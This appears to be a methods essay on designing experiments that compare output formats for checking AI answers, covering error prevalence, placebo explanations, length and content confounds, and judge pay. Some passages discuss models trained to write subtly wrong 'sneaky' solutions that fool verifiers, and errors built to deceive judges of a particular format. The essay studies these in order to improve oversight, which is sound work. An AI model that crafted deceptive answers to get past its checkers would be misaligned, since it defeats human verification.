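Format B looks 12 points worse, although the formats are equally easy to check. Using only questions that both models got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, removes this difference. The result then applies only to questions that are hard for both models.

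Experimenters sometimes search for errors that are especially hard to detect. McAleese and colleagues sampled ChatGPT solutions to difficult programming-contest problems until they had pairs in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the passing solution without running the code. They struggled on the hardest problems, and an AI critique of each solution didn't significantly help.

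The researchers suspect the comparison was lopsided, because they searched through many solutions to build each pair but sampled only one critique per solution. The same imbalance could make any format look useless, for example if an experimenter pairs the most deceptive of 100 wrong answers with the first explanation the AI writes.

### Matching errors across formats

Putting the same error into every format keeps one format from winning only because its errors are more obvious. It shows how well each format exposes a given mistake, but it doesn't show how each format holds up against an adversary who knows which format the judge will see. An error written for plain text may stand out in a graph, while another error would be harder to see in the graph. These false acceptance rates are invented:

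| | Judged as plain text | Judged as a graph |
|---|---|---|
| Errors written to deceive readers of plain text | 50% | 25% |
| Errors written to deceive readers of graphs | 35% | 45% |

An experimenter who uses only the first row will find that the graph halves false acceptance. When each format is tested on errors designed for it, the graph lowers the rate only from 50% to 45%. The first comparison suits natural errors, which aren't designed for a particular format, while the second is the one to use for soundness.

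Subtlety is hard to measure, but it can be approximated. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of each sneaky solution. From round to round, the average score rose while the worst portion's score stayed very low, which is consistent with solutions that are sound except in one place. An experimenter can run the same check on each format's wrong answers, or ask experts to find the errors without a time limit and compare how long they take for each format.

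The adversary also needs the same resources for every format. Kirchner and colleagues compared verifiers by the number of training steps a deceptive model needed to fool them. Some of the larger verifiers were not fooled within the 8,000 steps of the test. In an experiment with people, the experimenter could give the writers of deceptive answers the same number of hours and trial judges for each format, and report how many attempts they needed to fool someone.

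## How often the AI is wrong, and what judges are told about it

After preparing the wrong answers, the experimenter decides how many right ones to mix with them. The share of answers that are wrong is called the prevalence. Most experiments set it at or near half, as Palod and colleagues did, although most AI systems in use are wrong less often.

An even split between right and wrong answers gives good estimates of both error rates. Suppose an experimenter collects 200 verdicts per format, and judges accept 40% of the wrong answers and 80% of the right ones. If half the answers are wrong, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way on the 40% and about 8 on the 80%. If only 5% are wrong, the 40% is estimated from just ten verdicts and its margin grows to about 30 points, while the margin on the 80% only narrows to about 6.

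The drawback is that judges may be more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use. Research on fake news has the same problem. *The news we use*, a review of that field, found that 35.8% of studies used equal numbers of real and fake stories, although fake news may be less than 1% of the news people consume. *Determinants of individuals’ belief in fake news* describes two experiments with equal numbers of real and fake headlines, in which people marked only 44.6% and 40% of headlines as real, possibly because the experiment itself alerted them to the fakes.

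### Converting a result to another prevalence

Accuracy depends on the prevalence even if the judges behave in exactly the same way. Write p for the prevalence. Then:

accuracy = (1 − p) × true acceptance rate + p × (1 − false acceptance rate)

Suppose that with format A judges accept 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and that with format B they accept 80% and 35%. With half the answers wrong, B has the higher accuracy, at 72.5% against 67.5%. Here is what happens if a company uses the same formats to check 2,000 answers, of which 5% are wrong:

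| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 1,805 of 1,900 | 1,520 of 1,900 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 79% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 3.2% | 2.3% |

Now A has higher accuracy, although B still lets through fewer wrong answers. The accuracy ranking flips when 37.5% of answers are wrong. Accepting all 2,000 answers unread would be 95% accurate, which is higher than either format.

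The number of right answers rejected for each additional error caught is a more useful measure than accuracy. Switching from A to B stops 25 more wrong answers and rejects 285 more right ones, or about 11 needless rejections per additional error caught. In the experiment with half the answers wrong, the same switch would add only 0.6 needless rejections per additional error caught, so a reader who relied on the experiment alone would greatly underestimate the needless rejections that come with B.

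If a paper reports how often judges accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, readers can redo this calculation for their own AI's error rate, even if most answers in the paper's test set were wrong. But the calculation assumes that both acceptance rates stay the same when errors are rare, and research on visual search gives good reason to doubt this.

### The low-prevalence effect

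When targets are rare, as weapons are in airport screening and tumors are in radiology, people miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that started this line of research, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

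*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more inclined to say there was no target, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell images with a target from images without one did not change detectably. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be lower, but the shift is almost certainly in this direction.

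One explanation for why people miss rare targets is that they demand more evidence before calling something a target and give up the search sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to drifting attention.

When judges check AI answers, the target is a wrong answer and a miss is a false acceptance. If the effect carries over, judges who rarely meet a wrong answer will accept more answers, both right and wrong. In the example, suppose their criterion moves half a standard deviation towards accepting while their sensitivity stays the same. With format A, acceptance would rise from 95% to 98% for right answers and from 60% to 77% for wrong ones. With format B, it would rise from 80% to 91% and from 35% to 55%. Judges would still catch more errors with B than with A, but they would accept 55 of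 the 100 wrong answers instead of the 35 expected from the experiment.

Checking less when errors are rare can also be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a reviewer who needs 27 minutes to check a draft fully and loses ten hours if an error slips through. A full check saves time on average only if more than 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%, of the drafts contain an error. The reviewer in that test was a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and it checked more when the stated error rate was higher.

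### Rare errors in people checking AI

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test with people. Participants looked for a perfect T among letters with off-center crossbars, while a simulated AI drew a box around the letter it identified as the perfect T. The AI was right on 50% to 95% of the images, depending on the group. Participants knew only that the AI might not always be accurate, and they got no feedback on whether their own verdicts were right.

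The most informative images were those without a T in which the AI had boxed another letter. People could catch this error just by looking inside the box. Nearly everyone did so when the AI was often wrong, but the group whose AI was right 95% of the time caught significantly fewer of these errors than the group whose AI was right half the time. Overall accuracy was still higher with the better AI (97% versus 87%), because it gave people more correct answers to agree with.

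That result comes from 208 experienced online workers, and each person in the 95% group saw only two such errors. Three further experiments with less strictly selected workers showed no clear pattern. In one of them, people caught fewer false boxes when the AI was right 70% of the time than when it was right 80% or 90% of the time. The evidence that rare AI errors are harder to catch is therefore suggestive, but much weaker than the evidence from visual search.

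Studies of news headlines are closer to checking written answers. *The news we use* reports an experiment by Orchinik and colleagues in which people saw either 80% real and 20% fake headlines or the reverse. Each group was worse at detecting the rarer kind, as would happen if people shifted their criterion. In an experiment by Altay and colleagues, the share of fake headlines ranged from 17% to 83% and did not affect how well people told real from fake.

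### Judges who know that the AI is usually right

In a consultancy experiment where the adviser is wrong half the time, judges who always defer to it are right only half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *Confirmation Bias*, a 2026 paper at the AI conference AAAI, that this design gives equal statistical power for right and wrong answers but can't show what happens when judges know that the AI is generally reliable. So in their experiment the AI was right 75% of the time, and they told 106 freelancers that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

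Each freelancer got 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they estimated the probability of each option, saw GPT-4's answer, revised their estimates, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final verdict. Half of the freelancers also got research suggestions from GPT-4. Those with suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without were right 74% of the time. Both groups would have done about as well by copying GPT-4's answer every time.

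After the research, people in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. One participant explained that "more often than not, AI is correct". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Some of the added confidence may be reasonable, since a judge who looks for a contradiction and finds none has a little more reason to believe the answer. But the search was a weak test. Experts thought only 39% of the suggestions for the wrongly answered questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

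The study can't show how much of this deference came from the statement about the AI's reliability, because no group heard a different one. It also included only 12 questions that the AI got wrong.

An earlier experiment with 192 people shows that overall accuracy can hide a benefit when the model is mostly right. Participants chatted with a language model about questions of the same kind, and half first read arguments for both options. The model alone was right 75% of the time, the people who read the arguments 73%, and the others 69%. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the paper, reports that the arguments improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage. Because the model got a quarter of the questions wrong, a 10-point gain on those questions would add only 2.5 points to overall accuracy.

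### Telling judges the rate, or letting them find out

An experimenter can state the prevalence, say nothing about it, or let judges learn it from examples.

Stating it changes what people do. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to diagnose an invented disease from the main color of a tissue sample. An AI gave advice on 60 samples, and the advice was wrong on ten of them. One group heard beforehand that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third heard nothing about accuracy:

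| What the students heard | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|
| 20% are wrong | 13% |
| 80% are correct | 20% |
| Nothing | 29% |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the trials. The information didn't make students reject more of the right advice. But anyone could settle these cases by looking at the sample, so students could distrust the advice without making more mistakes. Judges who can't check an answer so easily might respond to the same warning by rejecting right answers as well as wrong ones.

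A more accurate idea of the error rate also doesn't explain why the warning worked. The students who had been told nothing followed wrong advice most often, even though their estimate of the error rate afterwards, 22%, was closer to the true 17% than the other groups' estimates of 27% and 35%.

Telling judges the rate can also be enough to produce the low-prevalence effect, even without feedback. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. The students knew the share of cancerous cells before each block and got no feedback after the practice trials. When the share was 10%, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells. The majority verdict of seven people missed slightly more, because most people were making the same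 mistake. In a similar cell-sorting study that Caruso and colleagues cite, people who got no feedback didn't shift their criterion when cancerous cells became rare. This may be because they had no reliable way to know how rare the cells were.

Telling judges nothing about the AI's accuracy avoids suggesting a number, but they will still form their own estimate. Without feedback, they can learn only from the errors they catch. Matzen and colleagues found that, among participants whose simulated AI was right half the time, those who overestimated its accuracy handled 67% of its errors correctly, compared with 85% for those who estimated it correctly. Overconfidence in the AI may have made people careless, or they may have overestimated its accuracy because they missed its errors.

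This can distort a comparison of formats. If one format makes errors easier to see, its judges will conclude that the AI is often wrong and become more suspicious of every answer, including the right ones. The format then changes the judges' criterion as well as their sensitivity. Telling every group the same true error rate reduces this difference in criterion.

Letting judges learn the rate from examples resembles real use more closely, but it takes many examples when errors are rare. At a prevalence of 5%, ten randomly chosen examples contain no errors 60% of the time. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, avoided this problem by fixing the number of errors. In their preregistered experiment, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail on one, three or five of them. They then saw a summary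 of the results and bid real money to use the tool themselves, which earned them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. An attempt would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents to someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate and cared only about their average winnings. Bids fell much less steeply, perhaps because people had to write the tool's instructions themselves and doubted that they could. Whether the errors were on the simplest or the most complex diagrams made no significant difference. The experiment measured willingness to use the AI, so it doesn't show whether people who had seen more errors would have caught more of them.

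Judges can also act on the rate they have learned from feedback rather than the true rate. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labeling platform. Everyone was scored on the same images, 20% of which were cancerous, but the platform mixed in other images that came with feedback, and either 20% or 50% of those were cancerous. People who got the 50% mix missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms.

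### Choosing a prevalence

When comparing formats, a sound default is to make half the answers wrong and tell every judge so. An even split gives the most precise estimates of both error rates for a given number of verdicts, and stating the rate gives every group the same information at the start. To predict performance in real use, the experimenter also needs some judges who see fewer wrong answers and know it. For these judges, 20% wrong answers is a practical compromise. With 200 verdicts per format, 40 are on wrong answers, so the error rate on those answers has a margin of error of about 15 points.

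*Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* offers a model for this. It tested whether its interventions still worked when false headlines made up 50%, 20% or 12.5% of the posts. Participants saw 40 true and 40 false headlines, 40 true and 10 false headlines, or those same 50 headlines plus 30 social posts that made no checkable claim. None of the experiments on AI errors above compared output formats at more than one prevalence, so it is unknown whether rare errors shift the acceptance rates equally in every format.

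Telling judges that only 5% of the answers are wrong when half of them are would be dishonest. It would also probably fail, because judges would stop believing the figure as they caught more errors, and they would do so soonest with the format that exposes errors best.

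## Separating format from length and content

Changing an output format usually changes the text's length and content too. In the bathroom floor example, the bare answer is three words long. The reasoning steps take about 36 words and include facts the bare answer leaves out, such as the length of each side in feet. If judges catch more errors with the steps, the cause could be the step-by-step layout, the extra facts, or the extra length.

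Four comparisons help to separate these explanations:

| Comparison | What differs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| The format and the answer alone | Layout, length and content | Whether the format helps at all |
| The format and equally long text that adds no information | Mainly content | Whether judges use the information or just react to seeing an explanation |
| The same content in two layouts | Layout | Whether the layout matters |
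| Two contents in the same layout | Content | Whether the content matters |

### The answer-only baseline

A justification can correct some verdicts and spoil others, and a comparison of average accuracy with the answer-only baseline hides this. Zhu and colleagues therefore sort the AI's answers into four groups. For each group, they calculate the share of verdicts that are right when judges see the justification:

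| | Verdict without the justification was wrong | Verdict without the justification was right |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | A | B |
| The answer is right | C | D |

Their score, balanced verifiability, is the average of the four shares:

balanced verifiability = (A + B + C + D) ÷ 4

A high A means the justification helps judges catch errors they would otherwise miss, and a low D means it leads them to reject right answers they would have accepted without it.

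Giving correct and wrong answers equal weight matters when a model is usually right. The language model Qwen3 solved 98% of a set of competition math problems, and small language models judged its solutions. The shares of wrong answers they caught were 0% and 17.5%, and the shares of correct answers they accepted were 92.1% and 96.9%. The judges were right about at least 90% of the answers overall, but their score is only 0.52 because they caught so few of the wrong ones. However, half of the score depends on the 2% of answers that were wrong, so chance can change it a lot.

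A judge who accepts everything, rejects everything, or always repeats the earlier verdict scores 0.5. But a judge who makes random mistakes can score well even when the justification is useless. If such a judge is right 84% of the time on every item, with or without the justification, all four shares are 84% and the score is 0.84. An experimenter can check for this by collecting a second round of answer-only verdicts and scoring them the same way. The justification has helped only if the verdicts made with it score higher than these.

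The 19 students in the study by Zhu and colleagues did no better with justifications than without, but they were already right 83.6% of the time unaided. This implies that they could settle about two thirds of the items alone, which left little room for improvement. Zhu and colleagues also admitted only students who passed a test of judging AI solutions, so the result is weak evidence about judges who need more help.

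### Text that adds no information

People sometimes respond to being given a reason, whatever the reason is. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Langer and colleagues in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was just "because I have to make copies". An explanation like this last one, which adds no information, is a placebo explanation.

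Eiband and colleagues tested placebo explanations in a study of 30 people using a mock diet app. The participants planned meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanations chose the salad, compared with four of the ten who saw real explanations and four of the ten who saw placebo ones. With such small groups, chance could explain the difference between none and four (p = 0.09).

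The placebo also wasn't empty. It told people that they would get the best result with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it, and that is a claim in favor of the recommendation. In a checkability experiment, a placebo should only repeat what the judge already knows. For the wrong answer to the floor problem, it could read:

> The floor is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, and each tile measures 6 inches. The question asks for the area in square feet. These measurements give an area of 60 square feet.

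A placebo explanation is about as long as the reasoning steps but has no intermediate results to check. Suppose judges accept 55% of wrong answers when they see the answer alone, 65% with the placebo and 50% with the steps (these numbers are invented). The steps lower false acceptance by 5 points compared with the answer alone, but by 15 points compared with the placebo. In this example, the content of the steps helps judges find errors, even though the mere presence of an explanation makes them more willing to accept wrong answers.

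In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used placebo explanations in a chess lesson. When people made a wrong move in practice, they saw the best move alone, with a placebo ("This move is the most advantageous"), or with a useful explanation ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). On later puzzles without help, the average score for speed and accuracy was 0.129 after useful explanations, 0.102 after placebos and 0.110 after no explanations. Only the difference between useful explanations and placebos was significant (p = 0.02).

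Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups, so a satisfaction survey alone would have missed the difference in learning. The evidence is modest because Shymanski and colleagues discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as incomplete, too slow or too full of mistakes. They also measured how well people learned chess, which is a different skill from checking answers.

A placebo can also lower acceptance. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer people followed the AI's predictions when these came with bogus explanations. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, an image classification study, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A clumsy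 placebo could therefore make judges suspicious and distort the comparison with the real format. Asking a few pilot judges whether anything about the placebo seems odd would reveal the problem.

Extra text can also draw attention away from what the judge needs to check. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that people who got explanations with the AI's advice spent less time looking at the shift plan. The explanations didn't significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they were.

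### Longer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether longer explanations make people more confident in an AI's answers. In the second experiment, 179 people estimated the probability that each answer was right. The shortest version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. A short explanation added a reason and typically had 24 to 34 words, and a long one had 64 to 115. Each question appeared about equally often in every version, so no version had easier questions.

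Confidence rose with each increase in length, but people got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.57 for the shortest version and 0.54 for the long explanations, and the statistical analysis favored no difference between them.

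Steyvers and colleagues didn't isolate length, because their long explanations also gave more reasons. For a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, the short explanation gave one reason and the long one added an argument about the carts' masses. The researchers also varied how sure the model sounded regardless of whether it was right, which probably pulled the AUC towards 0.5 at every length. The AUC was about 0.6 in a separate experiment that used the models' default explanations.

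The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and most participants lacked the knowledge to judge the answers. When participants replaced a model's multiple-choice answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. The result is good evidence about people who can't check an explanation's content, but people with more knowledge might have gained from the extra reasons.

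An experimenter can vary length alone by adding or removing repetition. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) points out that many models state the answer, explain it, and then state it again. Removing the restatement shortens the text without losing information.

Larger rewrites need a check that the content has stayed the same. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026), which studies how length affects models' own accuracy, offers two methods. The first pairs a longer and a shorter solution that a model wrote and that happen to follow the same plan. The second rewrites a single solution at both lengths and keeps its calculations fixed. In both, another model judges whether the reasoning in the pair is equivalent, with the numbers masked. An experimenter who uses wrong answers should also compare the numbers, because a rewrite can correct the error or add another.

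### The same content in two layouts

Zhou and colleagues kept the content constant by rendering one encoding of each solution in every format. *HoT* (2025) tested an even smaller change by having people check answers with or without highlights on the key facts in the reasoning. The highlights cut the average checking time from about 62 seconds to 47 and raised the share of correct answers that people accepted from 79% to 84%. But people with highlights caught only 55% of the wrong answers, fewer than people without them, so the highlights seem to have made people more willing to accept any answer.

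*What Else Do I Need to Know?* (2023) combines several controls in a study of 100 people using a question-answering system. Its four conditions make it possible to test each change separately:

| Condition | Compare it with | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| No background text | | |
| Relevant background | No background | The added information |
| Relevant and irrelevant background | Relevant background | The irrelevant text |
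| Relevant background with highlights | Relevant background | The layout |

Zhu and colleagues compared rewording with added information, using three small language models as judges. They reworded each justification in a formal style, as numbered steps, or more briefly. They also tried two ways of adding information. In the first, a model compared the solution with other attempts at the same problem and marked possible errors. In the second, a stronger model checked each factual claim, and the justification then included notes on claims that were false or that it couldn't verify. These are the changes in balanced verifiability for justifications from three models:

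| Change to the justification | Math problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.080 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.043 |
| Comparison with other attempts | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
| Notes from a stronger model | not tested | +0.026 to +0.086 |

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, only added information consistently helped judges catch errors, and each kind helped only in its own domain. They conclude that changing the presentation without changing the information doesn't help. This is slightly too strong, because on one of the two sets of factual questions, none of the nine rewordings lowered the score and most raised it a little.

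On grade-school math problems, rewording made the judges 6 to 19 points worse at catching the wrong answers they had accepted without a justification. Perhaps the rewording smoothed over awkward lines that would have drawn their attention.

The methods that added information may also have changed the tone. The instructions for comparing attempts told the model not to write a persuasive proof and to express doubtful steps tentatively. Tone probably explains little of the gain, because rewriting justifications to sound uncertain typically raised the score by less than 0.02.

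### Two contents in the same layout

An experimenter can also keep the layout and change what the text contains. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people AI predictions on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People were right 72.5% of the time when the predictions came with explanations by a language model, 55.5% when they came with explanations by experts, and 48.5% when they came alone. A study that tested only one kind of explanation would have given a misleading estimate of how much explanations in general can help.

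*Critical or Compliant?* independently varies whether the reasoning is correct and how confident it sounds. Its results can therefore show whether people react to an error or to the model's tone.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, fixed the answer and the evidence and varied only the account of how an AI had checked its answer. The judges were five language models, which reviewed restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each recommendation either met all of a customer's requirements or broke exactly one, and the evidence always included a review that revealed the problem. These are the results when the reviews carried no restaurant names:

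| Account of the checking | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% |
| Four-step summary | 50% | 99% |
| Seven steps, one for each check | 60% | 100% |
| Eight steps, with a claim to have rechecked one requirement | 60% | 100% |

The last row covered the requirement that a wrong recommendation broke, so its claim was false for wrong answers. The judges still caught these errors, but the longer accounts made them reject more right answers, and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Sensitivity hardly changed, with d′ going from 2.42 to 2.68, where 0 means being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. The judges had mostly shifted their criterion towards rejecting answers.

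The size of the shift depended on the judge. Between the first and last rows, false rejections rose from 58% to 96% for one Qwen model, but only from 22% to 30% for one version of Claude Opus and from 26% to 37% for another.

On average, judges rejected 39%, 50%, 60% and 60% of right answers after zero, four, seven and eight steps, which fits a simple effect of length quite well. Chen and colleagues argue that the judges reacted to the claims of checking and not just to length, because the eighth step didn't increase rejections further, but one more step adds little length. An eight-step account that described the task without claiming to have checked anything would have been a better test.

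Because the contrary evidence was always on screen, the study also can't show whether a detailed account would hide a less obvious error. People may also react differently from models. Palod and colleagues' human judges accepted more answers of both kinds when they saw a one-sided argument.

### Crossing layout and content

A two-by-two design tests layout and content together. Suppose an experimenter shows the same solutions as plain text or as a graph, with either the main steps only or every calculation. Judges accept 85% of right answers in all four groups, and these are their false acceptance rates (invented):

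| | Main steps only | Every calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 50% | 35% |
| Graph | 45% | 20% |

An experimenter who compared only brief text with a detailed graph would see false acceptance fall from 50% to 20% and might credit the graph with all 30 points. In the full table, the graph lowers false acceptance by 5 points when the content is brief and by 15 when it is detailed, an average of 10. Adding detail lowers it by 15 points in plain text and by 25 in the graph, an average of 20, so most of the improvement comes from the detail.

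The graph's benefit is also 10 points larger with detailed content, perhaps because a graph is mainly useful when there are many calculations to organize. But with 100 verdicts on wrong answers in each group, the margin of error is about 9 points for each of the two averages and about 18 points for this interaction, so these results would be only weak evidence that the interaction is real.

If the experimenter can run only two groups, it is better to keep the content fixed and compare the layouts at the level of detail the AI will use in practice.

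### Passages, explanations and whole documents

Many comparisons of real products change layout, length and content all at once. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had apparently extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation:

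| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | Model explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| True acceptance rate | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| False acceptance rate | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Seconds per correct verdict | 46 | 33 | 25 |

The acceptance rates for right and wrong answers are estimates from the reported accuracy and overall acceptance. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people with the model's explanation accepted almost all the right answers and more than twice as many wrong ones as the other groups did. The rates imply similar sensitivity in all three groups (d′ of about 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8), so the explanation mostly made people more willing to accept answers.

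The cause could be the content of the explanations or what people believed about them. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes objected to the wrong ones. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so participants had good reason to mistake one-sided arguments for independent checks. An accurate description might have made participants more careful.

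The groups were also given different facts. For simple answers, such as the location of a study, the type of support made no significant difference to accuracy. For answers that listed or summarized several points, people with the whole article were more accurate than people with the explanation. A fourth group that saw the explanation with the three paragraphs would show whether the explanation still misleads people when they can compare it with the source.

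### When extra information belongs to the format

Extra information is a legitimate part of a format if the format can't exist without it. Quotations have to include lines from the source, and two-sided arguments have to include an objection, so removing that information to make a comparison fair would remove the format too. The experimenter can still find out what the information contributes by showing it in a plainer form. In a debate about a story the judge can't read, for example, the experimenter could show the judge the quotations without the arguments.

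Information is a confound if both formats could have included it but only one did. If a stronger model draws the graphs while a weaker one writes the text, the graphs may perform better because they contain better reasoning. The fact-checking notes that Zhu and colleagues added could be shown just as easily in a separate list. The notes' benefit comes from the stronger model's knowledge, so it isn't evidence for any particular layout.

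Even a small layout change can add information. In a second version of their experiment, Chen and colleagues labeled each review with the restaurant it described. They treat this as a change in how the evidence appears, but without the labels the judges couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. With the longest account of the checking, the labels cut the Qwen model's false rejections from 96% to 65%. An experimenter who compared a labeled table with unlabeled text would wrongly attribute this gain to the table format.

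The right comparison depends on the decision it informs. A company choosing between two finished products needs to know which one works better as a whole, including any differences in information and length. The products should then have the same budget, so if one format includes web search results, the AI should be able to run the same search for the other. A researcher who wants to know whether graphs are easier to check than text needs to present the same reasoning in both.

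## Recruiting, training and paying judges

Some common ways of recruiting and paying judges attract people who accept every answer without reading it or ask a chatbot for the verdict. The experimenter learns nothing about the format from either kind of judge.

### Where judges come from

None of the studies discussed so far ran the same comparison of formats on crowd workers, freelancers, students and trained staff, so the effects in this table are educated guesses:

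| Source | False acceptance | False rejection | Whom the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd platforms | Nearer 50% if people click at random | Nearer 50% if people click at random | People who do paid tasks online |
| Freelancers hired for a skill | Lower, because they find more errors | Lower, because they recognize sound work | Skilled readers or programmers |
| Students | Higher if course credit is their only reason to check | Varies with the subject | Young, educated people, often from one university |
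| Trained staff | Lower for errors they have practiced on | Higher if their job rewards finding fault | Professional reviewers |

Crowd platforms also differ. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, with the same entry requirements. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Some of those Mechanical Turk participants may have been working together or using several accounts.

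### Screening, instructions and practice

Wen and colleagues hired 45 freelancers for their reading task and 20 students for their programming task, and had each judge ten practice items. They kept 35 freelancers and 10 students. The people they dropped included freelancers who agreed with whatever the model argued, and students who handed in ChatGPT-style evaluations or tested programs with badly formatted input.

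Screening judges for accuracy should lower both false acceptance and false rejection. Screening out people who always agree mainly lowers false acceptance, and it may raise false rejection because the remaining judges are more skeptical. The results then apply to people who have already shown they will contradict an AI, and less careful users would probably accept more wrong answers. The practice items need to cover every format equally. If they are all plain text, the experimenter will select people who are good at checking plain text.

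Instructions can change how readily judges reject answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, told participants that their adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. Like a stated error rate, such a warning may make judges reject more correct answers as well as more wrong ones, so every group should get the same wording. Results obtained with the warning may not hold for users who never see one.

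Practice helps judges get over their initial confusion with an unfamiliar format, which should reduce both kinds of error. But the result then applies to trained users and may overstate how well a newcomer would do.

### How pay sets the criterion

A judge who wants to earn as much as possible should accept an answer only if it is likely enough to be right, and the pay rule determines how likely that is. Write q for the judge's estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Let G be how much more the judge earns by accepting a right answer than by rejecting it, and L how much more by rejecting a wrong answer than by accepting it. Accepting pays better when:

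q > L ÷ (G + L)

Palod and colleagues paid judges $3.00 plus 25 cents for each correct verdict. Accepting a right answer earned 25 cents more than rejecting it, and accepting a wrong answer earned 25 cents less than rejecting it, so judges could expect to earn more by accepting any answer that seemed more than 50% likely to be right. If the study had also deducted 50 cents for each wrong answer accepted, judges would have lost 75 cents by accepting a wrong answer instead of rejecting it, and the threshold would have been 75%. They would then probably have accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected more right ones, even if they were no better at telling the two apart.

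Palod and colleagues added the bonus so that participants wouldn't accept or reject by default. But four of the eight answers were right, so a participant who accepted them all without reading earned $4.00, while one who judged every answer correctly earned $5.00. Some 20 minutes of careful reading therefore earned a participant only $1.00 more.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, add the cost of effort to this calculation. A person can accept the AI's answer or work out their own. Accepting pays at least as well when:

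AI's chance of being right ≥ person's own chance − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

Suppose a study pays 6 pence for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and a judge would want 1.5 pence for the effort of solving the problem. Solving it is then worthwhile only if it raises the judge's chance of being right by more than 25 percentage points. A judge who would be right 80% of the time alone does better to accept the answer of an AI that is right 60% of the time, because solving the problem would add only 20 points. Low pay can therefore lead sensible judges to accept many wrong answers, even if the format isn't misleading.

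Holstein and colleagues tested three pay rules on 180 people who identified distorted images with an AI's suggestion on the screen:

| Pay per correct image | Accepted the suggestion without trying | The same, on images where the AI did better than people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 50.5% | 73.4% | 64.3% |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving it oneself | 13.0% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving it oneself when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 52.3% | 65.3% |

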